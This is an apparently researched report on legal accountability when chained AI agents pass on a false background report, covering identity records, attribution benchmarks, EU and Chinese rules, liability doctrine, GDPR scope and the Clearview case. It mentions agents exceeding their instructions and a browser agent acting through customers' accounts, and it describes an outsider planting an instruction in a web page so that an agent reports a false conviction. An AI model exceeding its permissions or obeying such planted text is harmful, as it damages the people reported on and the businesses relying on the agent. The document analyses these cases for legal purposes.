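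In February 2026, a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on agent identity. The centre proposed a demonstration project built on existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, and asked for comments on identifying agents, delegating authority to them and logging their actions. NIST also started a wider initiative on agent standards that month, but neither the paper nor the initiative requires companies to keep a record of delegation.

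### Where the record breaks

The trail probably breaks most often at the API key, a fixed password for a program. If ten agents and three employees use the same key, the log shows only one account. An earlier version of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues calls fixed keys "an antipattern for agent identity", according to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*. SecureW2 sells the certificates that would replace these keys, but the criticism still holds.

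Resellers cause a similar break in the record because they replace the customer's credential with their own. Even if the London agency's token were perfect, the record would stop at the reseller in Singapore. Only the reseller could match the request that reached California to its customer, if it had kept the information needed to do so.

An agent may also act with its user's own login. Suppose the recruiter has left her email account open on a computer that the agent controls. The agent can send the French report to Lyon without a delegation token, and the email system will record the recruiter as the sender. Reece points out that if an agent acts with the principal's own credentials, no record can prove that someone other than the agent approved an action.

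The record is also unclear when an agent creates another agent that shares its key, because their signatures are identical. This may matter little within one company, since the company may have to answer for both agents, but it matters a great deal if the new agent works for someone else.

Finally, the companies that hold the logs may be competitors, and each log may be evidence against its owner. A company can make its log tamper-evident by including a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. The company could still delete the whole log or refuse to hand it over. Depositing a daily hash with an outsider would prove that the log had existed, though a claimant may need a court order to see the log itself.

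### Naming the agent that made the mistake

A complete record of who authorised what may still not show which agent went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could work that out. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success.

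The researchers tested three ways for models to search the log: reading it all at once, reading it one step at a time, and repeatedly halving the section to search. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Models were better at finding the agent when they read the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when they read it step by step.

Later methods improved on this. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), West, Weng and colleagues had the model propose a cause and a correction, then predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded. This method found the right step in 47% of failures in automatically generated systems, compared with 17% for the baseline. In hand-built systems, which tend to produce longer logs, it found the right step in 29% of failures, compared with 12%. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on failures created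 by planting errors and by replaying runs with single steps corrected. On Who&When, the model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18%.

These scores come from 2025 models, and current ones probably do better. But the tests were easier than a real dispute in one respect, because the models had a single log of the whole run. The applicant in Brussels would have to start with log fragments from several companies, and some fragments would be missing.

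The definition of the decisive step also differs from that of legal fault. If the Californian model produced the false conviction, its answer is the decisive step, because a correct answer would have prevented everything that followed. A court might still blame the London agency for acting on a serious allegation without checking it. An automated analysis can help an expert decide where to look, but at these error rates it should not determine who is liable.

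### Telling people whom an agent acts for

The EU has begun to ask that AI agents disclose their principals. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires that providers of AI systems that interact directly with people design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. In point 31 of its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission adds that agents must disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". If a provider cannot predict whether its agent will deal with people, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. At key steps, including when it relies on another AI system's output, the agent should also identify itself to the people instructing it.

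The disclosure does not have to include proof. Point 36 mentions agents that disclose their identity in a verifiable way "to the extent feasible". A footnote suggests using the EU's digital identity wallets, which can store signed statements about an agent's identity and permissions.

Suppose the AI Act covers the London agency's agent, and a person at the employer in Lyon can reply to its messages. Under point 31, that person should learn that the agent is an AI system acting for the agency. As with the marking duty, the guidelines exempt exchanges between machines that are not meant for a person, so agents further up the chain could often stay anonymous. The applicant never deals with an agent, so she would learn nothing from the duty, and her best hope would be that the employer kept the message.

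The guidelines do not bind courts, so it is also uncertain whether a court would uphold point 31. Article 50(1) does not mention the principal, and Conventus Law, commenting on the draft guidelines, noted that the AI Act does not even use the word "agent". The Commission reasons that people need to know where authority comes from and who is accountable for what an agent does. That is sensible, but a company could argue that point 31 adds a duty the legislature did not write. The argument matters because fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

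### China's divided identity scheme

A Chinese scheme takes nearly the opposite approach. It hides the principal from everyone an agent deals with but lets the state identify the principal. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes this national system, which was built for public launch in the third quarter of 2026. Several of the authors work for bodies that help run it, and the paper covers the design but reports no results from use.

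The scheme divides the knowledge between two agencies:

1. A person proves her identity once to a service of the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a facial check.
2. The ministry's service gives the State Information Center a reference number for her, without her name. Other organisations would get different numbers for the same person.
3. She registers each agent's public key with the State Information Center, which issues a credential confirming that a verified person stands behind the agent.
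4. The agent uses the credential to prove this to any service that asks, and the service keeps a record of the call.
5. To trace an agent, a legal authority first orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry's service to match it to a name.

The ministry's service can identify the person but not her agents, and the State Information Center can identify only the agents. The China Internet Network Information Center gives each agent a readable address, similar to an email address, and holds no identity data. Companies use the national register of organisations instead, because their identities are mostly public already.

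The argument for the scheme is that it protects people's privacy from businesses. Somebody who runs an agent may not want every platform and trading partner to know who she is, since companies can exploit or leak what they know. Under the scheme, these companies don't have her name, and a thief who broke into one agency would get only half of the link to her identity. The scheme's proponents also argue that a harmed person needs a way to identify a specific defendant, which monitoring or a reputation score cannot provide.

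The scheme protects much less against the state. Both agencies are part of the state, and nothing technical stops an authority that can compel both from tracing someone. The system does not notify the person traced, and no oversight body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to review a complete trace. He and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and concede that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to cooperate would resist abuse better. They defend the division between the two agencies on the grounds that it comes from the existing national identity service, which the state would have to rebuild for a cryptographic scheme of that kind.

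The scheme can also fail to identify the right agent or person. Joining is voluntary, so an agent may have no credential. Agents created by another agent can share its key, so a trace may lead only to the group. Someone can also pay a stranger to register an agent, and the trace then correctly identifies the stranger, who had little to do with the harm.

### Why agent identities stop at borders

Suppose an individual in Shanghai ran the reseller in the example and had registered its agent under the Chinese scheme. The Indian firm could hold valid proof that the agent was registered to a verified person, and the applicant in Brussels could obtain a copy, but it would not give her the person's name. A Belgian court cannot itself compel the two Chinese agencies to disclose it, so she would depend on a Chinese authority to identify the person.

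He and colleagues accept that their model does not work across jurisdictions. They predict that a country with strong legal safeguards should refuse tracing requests from a country without them unless the request passes the first country's legal process. The market for agents would then split between countries with strong safeguards and those without. Businesses might prefer agents whose owners they could identify in court, though they may risk using others that are cheaper.

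Even when the name is not hidden, somebody has to vouch for a foreign identity. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, an electronic signature service from outside the EU gets the same legal standing as a qualified EU service only if the EU has recognised it, by agreement or by a formal decision. In 2022 the UN's trade law commission published a model law under which countries would recognise foreign digital identities at least as reliable as their own, but it has no effect in a country until that country enacts it. In the meantime, software can confirm that a signature is mathematically valid, but a court may still want ordinary evidence of who owns the key.

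### Whether the record should name a country or a law

Neither the simplified token above nor the sample entry by Liu and colleagues has a field for a country or a governing law. Adding one to the token would be easy because its format accepts extra fields. Blycha and colleagues go further and propose that each agent carry a "legal context clause" that applies the relevant laws to each act while the agent runs.

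This could help companies that already have a contract. If the London agency and the Indian firm had agreed on English law, the record could point to that clause, and an agent could refuse a request that the clause forbids.

A field naming the governing law would do little for the applicant. She never agreed to that choice of law, so two companies cannot normally settle her rights by writing "Singapore law" into a token. The companies would also be filling in the field too early. When the London agent orders the check, nobody knows that the applicant will suffer losses in both Belgium and France, and which law applies may depend partly on those losses.

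The record would be more useful if it held facts and left the legal conclusion to a court. It could include the principal's legal name and country of registration, the contract, and the countries where the principal expects to use the output. If the token showed that the report was for a job in Lyon, the Indian firm could hardly claim later that it had not foreseen use in France, which is why some companies would rather not record where the output will be used.

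An agent might also try to work out the jurisdiction for itself. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) expect that AI systems will have to do this to follow the right country's law. An agent could use location data, information about its user or deployer, and the contracts between the parties. Developers could give it an up-to-date database of each country's law, or write rules for choosing which country's law applies into its instructions. Kolt and colleagues call for tests of how accurately systems make these choices, and ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the authority to make them.

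The main difficulty is missing facts, and better models would not remove it. The London agent has information that the employer is in Lyon and may find a Brussels address in the report, but it probably has no information that a Californian model wrote the text. It could still list the countries whose law might apply, follow the strictest rule where the rules are compatible, and refer conflicts to a person. The agent's answer would not bind a court, but a log showing that it had identified Belgium and France would be good evidence of what the agency could have foreseen.

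## Deciding which company or person the law treats as responsible

Records can show the applicant in Brussels which accounts, models and agents handled the false report, but she can only bring a claim against a person or a company. Statutes use roles to connect people and companies to what software did, and each statute defines its own roles. One firm can be a *provider* under the EU AI Act, a *controller* under data protection law and a party to a contract that its agent made.

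A company's role gives it duties but doesn't by itself make it liable. The applicant usually also has to show that the company breached a duty and that the breach caused her loss. The EU roles described here apply only if the statute covers the company, which for a company outside the EU depends on separate territorial tests.

### Relaying

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) limits the liability of companies that carry or store other people's information. It contains three protections:

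- *Mere conduit* (Article 4) covers a company that transmits information over a network, as long as it doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the information.
- *Caching* (Article 5) covers a company that keeps temporary copies to speed up later transmissions, on similar conditions.
- *Hosting* (Article 6) covers a company that stores information for a customer and doesn't know that it is illegal. If the company finds out, it keeps the protection only by acting promptly to remove the content.

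The DSA's preamble allows technical changes that leave the information intact. An intermediary that converts an answer from one API's format to another's should therefore keep its protection from liability, but one that translates the answer into another language would probably lose it.

A telecoms company that carries the reseller's traffic is plainly a mere conduit, but it is doubtful whether the reseller is one. The protections cover information that a customer provides, but the false report came from the reseller's own supplier. The reseller may also choose which model answers. A court could reasonably see it as a seller of AI answers instead of a carrier. The DSA may not apply to it in any case, because the Act covers services offered to users in the EU and this reseller sells to a firm in India.

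A company with a good DSA defence may still be responsible for personal data. In *Russmedia* (2025), somebody had posted a false advertisement containing a woman's photos and phone number on an online marketplace. The EU's Court of Justice held that the marketplace was responsible for the data in the advertisement and could not use the DSA's predecessor to escape its data protection duties.

The AI Act is more lenient toward companies that only carry content. Its duties fall mostly on providers and on *deployers*, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal non-professional purposes. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission explains that authority means taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, even without technical control. A company that only transmits or receives other people's AI-generated content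 is therefore not a deployer. But a reseller that sells the model under its own brand may count as a provider.

In the United States, the main protection from liability is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The protection does not apply if the service helped to create or develop the information, even in part. A reseller that passes on an answer unchanged can argue that the model company provided it. The model company has a harder case, because it must argue that somebody else provided what its own model generated.

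A company could argue that the model is a neutral tool that recombines its users' prompts and other people's writing. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending Section 230 as far as possible, and some have already excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". An article in the Daily Journal counters that people also build sentences from words they already know, and this has never excused them from liability for defamation. This argument is most persuasive when the false statement originated with the chatbot.

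Two rulings by the same Californian federal judge on 24 March 2026 show how the distinction can work (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). The plaintiffs in both cases had lost money or had their likeness misused in share scams advertised on Meta's platforms. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge held that Section 230 protected Meta. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the text and images. The judge wrote that the scammers had inspired the wording, "but that language is still the creation of Meta", and he refused to apply Section 230.

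*Bouck* gives claimants limited support, because the judge decided only whether the allegations, if true, could defeat the protection. In June he dismissed the case anyway because federal securities law barred the claims. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still describes the status of AI features that evaluate, transform or summarise content as an open question. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to exclude generated content from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Fortune. On the statute's present wording, *Bouck* is more persuasive for newly written text, because it is hard to see who else "provided" a conviction that the model invented.

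### Transforming

The AI Act distinguishes changing an output from changing a system. The Indian firm's second agent changes an output when it translates the report, which does not by itself make anyone a provider. The firm is a provider because it built its agents and runs them under its own name, while the Californian company remains the provider of the underlying model. Nannini and colleagues accordingly treat the agent and the model as two separately regulated objects. The European Commission agrees that the existing definitions of systems and models cover agents, though it calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

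A company that changes somebody else's system can become its provider. Article 25 sets out when this happens for *high-risk* systems, a category that includes tools for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company takes over the provider's role in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
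- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. If the London agency set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank candidates, the change of purpose could make the agency a provider. The original provider would then no longer be the provider of that system, but it would still have to share the necessary information unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

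In 2025, the Commission suggested that a company that modifies a general-purpose model should become the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the modifier would have to use more than 10²⁴, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that smaller modifications comply. The model's documentation could go out of date without anyone having a clear duty to correct it.

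Under data protection law, responsibility depends on who makes the decisions. Article 4 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, defines a *controller* as whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* as whoever handles the data on the controller's behalf. UK law uses the same definitions. The label in the contract is not conclusive. A processor may choose technical details such as software, but a controller decides whose data to collect, how long to keep it and who may see it.

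Article 28 requires a processor to follow the controller's documented instructions and to get permission before using a subcontractor. If a processor starts deciding the purposes and means itself, it becomes a controller for that processing. If the Singapore reseller only forwards the report, it is probably a processor or a processor's subcontractor. If it also keeps copies to build its own database of job applicants, it becomes a controller of that database.

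A processor doesn't become a controller by following instructions to translate a report, either. The Indian firm is probably a controller because it chooses which sources to search and how much a conviction lowers the score. If it makes those choices together with the London agency, they are *joint controllers* under Article 26. They must then agree on an arrangement that divides their duties, but the applicant can exercise her rights against either of them, regardless of the arrangement's terms.

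Turning a report into a score can even count as making a decision about the applicant. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency made an automated decision when it calculated a person's score, if a lender drew strongly on that score in deciding whether to contract with them. The London agent flagged the application because of the Indian firm's score, so the firm might struggle to argue that it had only supplied information.

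### Acting

When an agent places an order or sends an email, the law has to determine whose act it was. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, addressed this question for contracts in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Article 7 attributes an automated action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on, or otherwise to the person who used the system for that purpose. That person cannot avoid attribution merely by showing that the outcome was unexpected.

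Under UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law, a court should identify the user as the person with the strongest link to the action. It may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the individual operation. The London agency would therefore be the user if its agent ordered a background check, even if another company hosted the agent.

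An optional provision, Article 8, limits this result. Suppose the agency's agent orders 5,000 checks on an applicant instead of one. The Indian firm could not rely on the order if the agency could not reasonably have expected it and the firm should have realised this. Article 8 may matter in disputes between the two companies, but the applicant has no contract with either. At most, the Model Law would help her show that the agency had ordered the report. The Model Law also applies only where a country has enacted it, and it does not settle any claim the user has against the supplier of the system.

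American law reached a similar position a generation ago. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also accepts contracts that electronic agents make, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie notes that this condition leaves courts discretion to decide when attribution is appropriate.

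Outside contract law, the best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could book a flight and apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days. According to another page on the airline's website, the discount was not available after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

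The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. He received 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

People often cite *Moffatt* for more than it decided. The claim succeeded because Air Canada had been careless, and the decision does not make companies liable for every chatbot error. It was a small claim against the company whose website gave the answer, and the tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's supplier was liable. The well-known argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity was the tribunal's own description of what Air Canada was suggesting "in effect".

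California has since barred a version of that argument. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may present evidence that others were at fault. *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the bill, reports that business groups had worried an earlier version would exclude such evidence. According to the same analysis, no defendant is known to have used the autonomy defence successfully. The statute therefore probably has little effect on verdicts.

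Other cases concern the company that supplies an agent. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent, in the legal sense of a representative. In another case, an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that had shopped through customers' accounts. Baker McKenzie reports that the court provisionally ordered that the agent stop, because it was not persuaded that users' permission to enter the site automatically extended to the agent. The order is on hold during an appeal.

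### Does the law always lead to somebody?

Many lawyers conclude that existing rules leave no vacuum. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system is not a legal person, so responsibility for what it does must fall on a person or company, or on nobody.
2. Somebody chose to use the system for the task, and the law can attribute its action to them.
3. The system's autonomy, or a surprising result, does not break that link.
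4. People keep their ordinary legal duties when they use software to act for them.
5. Therefore, somebody is always liable for the harm.

The first four steps are well supported. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality, and the Model Law adopts the next two steps for contracts. Under Article 10 of the Model Law, using an automated system does not excuse a party that breaks the law. *Moffatt* and the Californian statute support the same conclusion outside contract law.

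However, the conclusion does not follow from the first four steps. They establish that there is somebody whose conduct a court can examine, but that person may have met every duty. UNCITRAL's guide treats attribution as only a preliminary step towards liability. The conclusion also requires that somebody breached a duty, or that the case falls under a rule of *strict liability*, which makes a defendant pay even without fault.

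When an agent does something its user never expected, Blycha and colleagues argue that the law requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens. They add that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have put companies on notice. This argument is convincing for the false conviction, because it is common knowledge that models invent facts. But a company can foresee a risk, take every reasonable precaution and still cause harm. Under negligence law, the victim would then usually bear the loss.

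An outsider could also hide an instruction in a web page that the Indian firm's agent reads, telling it to report the applicant as a convicted fraudster. The outsider is the obvious wrongdoer but is probably anonymous. The firm is still responsible for guarding against this well-known form of attack, and a court could find it negligent if it had no defences. European data protection law also helps the applicant. In a 2023 case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax authority, the Court of Justice held that a controller is not excused merely because a third party carried out the attack, and must prove that it was in no way responsible for the damage. A court might extend this reasoning to planted instructions.

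An *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download and run, may have no continuing supplier, for example because its developer has dissolved or is a group of volunteers. Whoever runs the model still has duties, and the European Commission's guidelines confirm that an open-source licence does not exempt an AI system from the Act's transparency rules. Those rules don't cover an open-source model that is not itself a system. The applicant would therefore lose evidence about how the model works and one possible defendant, but not every defendant. Her problem would be much worse if the person running the model were anonymous.

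Assigning responsibility is even harder when several companies each contribute a little. Suppose the model wrote that the applicant was a "possible match" for a convicted fraudster. The first Indian agent dropped the word "possible", the second gave her a failing score, and the London agent acted on the score without checking it. Each company could say that its own contribution was too small to matter.

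If more than one company is responsible for the damage, Article 82 of the GDPR makes each liable to the claimant for the full amount, and whichever company pays can recover the others' shares. Suppose a court awarded €60,000 and put the shares at 50% for the London agency, 30% for the Indian firm and 20% for the Californian company. The claimant could collect everything from the agency, which could then seek €18,000 from the Indian firm and €12,000 from the Californian company. If each company were liable only for its own share, she would lose €18,000 if the Indian firm could not pay. She cannot recover anything under Article 82, however, if nobody breached the GDPR. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places specifically on processors or departed from lawful instructions.

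### The case that gaps remain

Rossini (2026) takes the opposing view in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, arguing that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. A developer usually has no contract with the injured person and does not decide what its customers do with an answer. It can also point to warnings in its terms that answers may be wrong.

Those arguments can succeed in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the statement, and partly because there was no proof that the company was negligent. The applicant has a stronger case on one point, because the employer in Lyon believed the report. However, the Californian company could reply that its customers had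 removed the warnings.

Criminal law is a second source of difficulty. The main American hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove if an agent chose the method by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might leave nobody liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks take the opposite view and think existing liability laws work better than new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports both views in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

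In Europe, the complaint is more about proof. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the resulting gaps and the case for a new proposal. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not cover the applicant's lost earnings.

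Defenders of existing law have several replies. California's statute expressly covers developers of AI systems, and Baker McKenzie expects the law on defective products and missing warnings to play a significant role in Californian cases. The state is also testing how far a developer's duties go. Blycha and colleagues report that it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Finally, if the company that used the AI must pay, the victim is compensated and that company can pursue the developer for the money.

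The last reply works only if the user can pay, the developer's contract allows the claim, and compensation is the only purpose of liability. Liability is also meant to prevent errors, and a developer that rarely pays has less reason to prevent the ones only it can fix. The dispute is partly about prevention, so finding the applicant one solvent defendant would not end it.

A bill by Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether companies that deploy agents should face strict liability. They warn that strict liability could discourage the use of agents if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

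### Contracts and indemnities

Companies in a chain usually agree in advance who will bear the cost of a claim. An *indemnity* is a promise to reimburse the other party for a specified loss. It binds only the companies that agreed to it, so it does not limit whom the injured person can sue.

Suppose the London agency pays the applicant €60,000. The Indian firm has promised to indemnify the agency for up to €25,000, and the firm's contract with the reseller excludes liability for inaccurate answers. The agency recovers €25,000 from the firm and bears the other €35,000, while the firm cannot recover its €25,000 from the reseller. If the firm were insolvent, the agency would bear the whole amount, and the applicant would still receive €60,000.

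Contracts can also affect regulatory duties, but only to a limited extent. Article 25's rule on putting one's own name on a high-risk system applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*. This clause lets the brand owner and the original provider divide the work of complying, but the rule on substantial modifications has no such clause. Under the GDPR, a processor that hires a subcontractor remains fully liable to the controller for the subcontractor's failures.

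Standard terms for agents are still at an early stage. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for contracts between businesses, but the European Law Institute has not adopted them.

### The roles in the example

The table gives the most likely roles, supposing that the EU AI Act and European data protection law reach every company.

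| Company | What it did | Role under the AI Act | Role in data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company, California | Generated the answer | Provider of the model | Processor; controller if it uses the data for its own purposes, such as training |
| Reseller, Singapore | Relayed the answer | None if it only relays; possibly provider if it sells the model as its own | Processor; controller of any data it keeps for itself |
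| Background-check firm, India | Adopted, translated and scored the report | Provider and deployer of its agents | Controller, perhaps jointly with the agency |
| Recruitment agency, London | Ordered the check, flagged the application and sent the report on | Deployer of its own agent; also provider if it built the agent | Controller |
| Employer, Lyon | Rejected the applicant | None if it only received the report | Controller |

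The London recruitment agency has no role under the AI Act for the Indian firm's agents if it only bought a report. The European Commission gives the similar example of a company that commissions an advertisement without controlling whether or how the advertising agency uses AI. If the recruitment agency had specified how the Indian firm's agents should score applicants, it might have enough authority over them to be a deployer.

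On these facts, the Indian firm and the London agency are the applicant's most promising defendants. The firm presented an allegation as a finding, and the agency acted on it, apparently without asking her whether it was true. The employer is also a possible defendant because it made the final decision. The case against the Californian company depends on whether its log shows that the answer it sent included the conviction.

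## Testing whether data protection law applies

The applicant in Brussels wants to use the GDPR against every company in the chain, because it gives her rights to see and correct her data and to claim compensation. She can use it only against companies within its territorial scope, which Article 3 defines. A company can be a controller or a processor and still fall outside that scope.

### The tests in Article 3

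An investigator can put three questions to each company in turn, and one yes is enough:

1. *Establishment:* does the company have an establishment in the EU, and does it process the data in the context of that establishment's activities? If so, the GDPR applies wherever the servers are and wherever the person lives.
2. *Goods or services:* does the processing relate to an offer of goods or services to people in the EU? Free services count.
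3. *Monitoring:* does the processing relate to monitoring people's behaviour, as far as that behaviour takes place in the EU?

The main guide to these tests is the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)* (2019). The Board brings together the national data protection authorities, and its guidelines influence courts but do not bind them.

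An establishment requires real activity through a stable arrangement. For an online business, a single employee in the EU may be enough, but a website that Europeans can open is not. The data processing must also have a sufficient link to what the establishment does. In one of the Board's examples, a Chinese online shop processes all its data in China but has a Berlin office that markets the shop to Europeans. The GDPR covers the shop's processing for those European sales because the office's work is closely connected to them. Having an employee in Berlin whose work was unrelated to the processing would not be enough.

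HSF Kramer's *EDPB adopts final guidelines on GDPR extra territoriality* (2019) stresses that the services test requires a company to intend to target individuals in the EU. Selling to a European company is therefore not enough by itself.

The European Data Protection Board applies Article 3 of the GDPR to each processing activity, not to a company as a whole. A Californian firm may have to follow the GDPR when it answers a user in Berlin but not when it answers one in Mumbai. Each company in a chain also needs its own test, even if they all handle the same report.

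A processor's location does not by itself bring its customer within the GDPR. Suppose a Mexican retailer that serves only Mexicans hires a Spanish firm to manage its customer data. The Spanish firm must follow the GDPR's rules for processors, but the GDPR does not apply to the retailer, because a hired processor is not the retailer's establishment. If it were, anyone who rented a server in Frankfurt would bring all their customers' data under EU law.

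However, a customer's activity can bring its processor under the GDPR. In *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), the UK's Upper Tribunal relied on another of the Board's examples, in which a Canadian developer uses an app to monitor people in the EU. The American company that maintains the app for the developer is subject to the GDPR for that work because it is helping to carry out the monitoring, even if it never chose to deal with Europeans.

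### The Clearview litigation

Clearview AI is an American company whose software copies photographs of faces from public web pages. The software converts each face into a list of numbers and stores similar faces close together. By October 2022 its database held more than 20 billion images. A customer, typically a police force, uploads a photograph and receives the closest matches, with links to the pages they came from. Clearview had no office in the UK, and its customers were abroad except during a trial in 2019 and 2020.

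In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7,552,800 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. The case involved both the EU GDPR, which applied in the UK until the end of 2020, and the UK GDPR, which replaced it. The UK GDPR has the same tests, with the UK in place of the EU. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, because Clearview served foreign states' law enforcement and security work. The Upper Tribunal set that ruling aside in October 2025.

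The judges held that Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour. Clearview had argued that monitoring requires somebody to watch or analyse, and that its staff could not see the data. The judges compared its system to a hotel camera left recording in the lobby. The hotel monitors its guests even if nobody views the recording, because it made the recording in case somebody needed it. Clearview similarly collected data and sorted it by person so that customers could use it later. Its material on one man showed him smoking, performing music and carrying a handgun, and included more than one police mugshot.

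The judges gave a second reason, which could matter more for AI supply chains. Even if only the customers monitored people, Clearview's processing was "related to" that monitoring, and Article 3 does not require the same company to do both. Clearview's barrister conceded that the company would be in "grave difficulty" if the ordinary meaning of "related to" decided the point. She argued that courts should read laws with effects abroad as narrowly as tenable, out of respect for other states. The judges rejected this argument because the legislature had expressly chosen to regulate companies abroad.

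Clearview also objected that a foreign supplier cannot know what each customer does with its results. This is a serious objection, since a company ought to be able to find out which laws it must follow. The judges answered that Clearview knew the general use because it marketed the service as a tool for investigating people. The same answer would work against a company that sells background checks, but it would be much weaker against the supplier of a general-purpose model, which sells the same service to novelists and accountants.

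The law did not cover foreign states' own processing, as both sides agreed, but the judges found no authority for extending a state's immunity to an independent private supplier. They sent the question of whether Clearview had broken any data protection rule back to the lower tribunal.

Clearview got permission to appeal in December 2025, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three issues as Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner, described them:

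- whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK
- whether its processing relates to its customers' monitoring
- whether serving foreign states takes that processing outside the UK GDPR

According to the charity, Clearview must lose the appeal if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people. The court might then say little about how suppliers relate to their customers, which would be more useful for a chain of agents. The Upper Tribunal's reading is also only persuasive authority in the EU. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have also applied data protection law to Clearview, by treating the company itself as monitoring people in their countries.

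### Action against foreign chatbot providers

Regulators have had an easier task with chatbots that the public uses directly, because the provider usually offers a service to people in the EU. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI, which then had no EU establishment, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored access about a month later, after making changes. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the Californian company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million.

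In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante rejected this and ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner relied on the DeepSeek app's German description in the app stores and its ability to work in German. These are strong evidence that DeepSeek offered its service to people in Germany, and its lack of a German office did not weaken that evidence.

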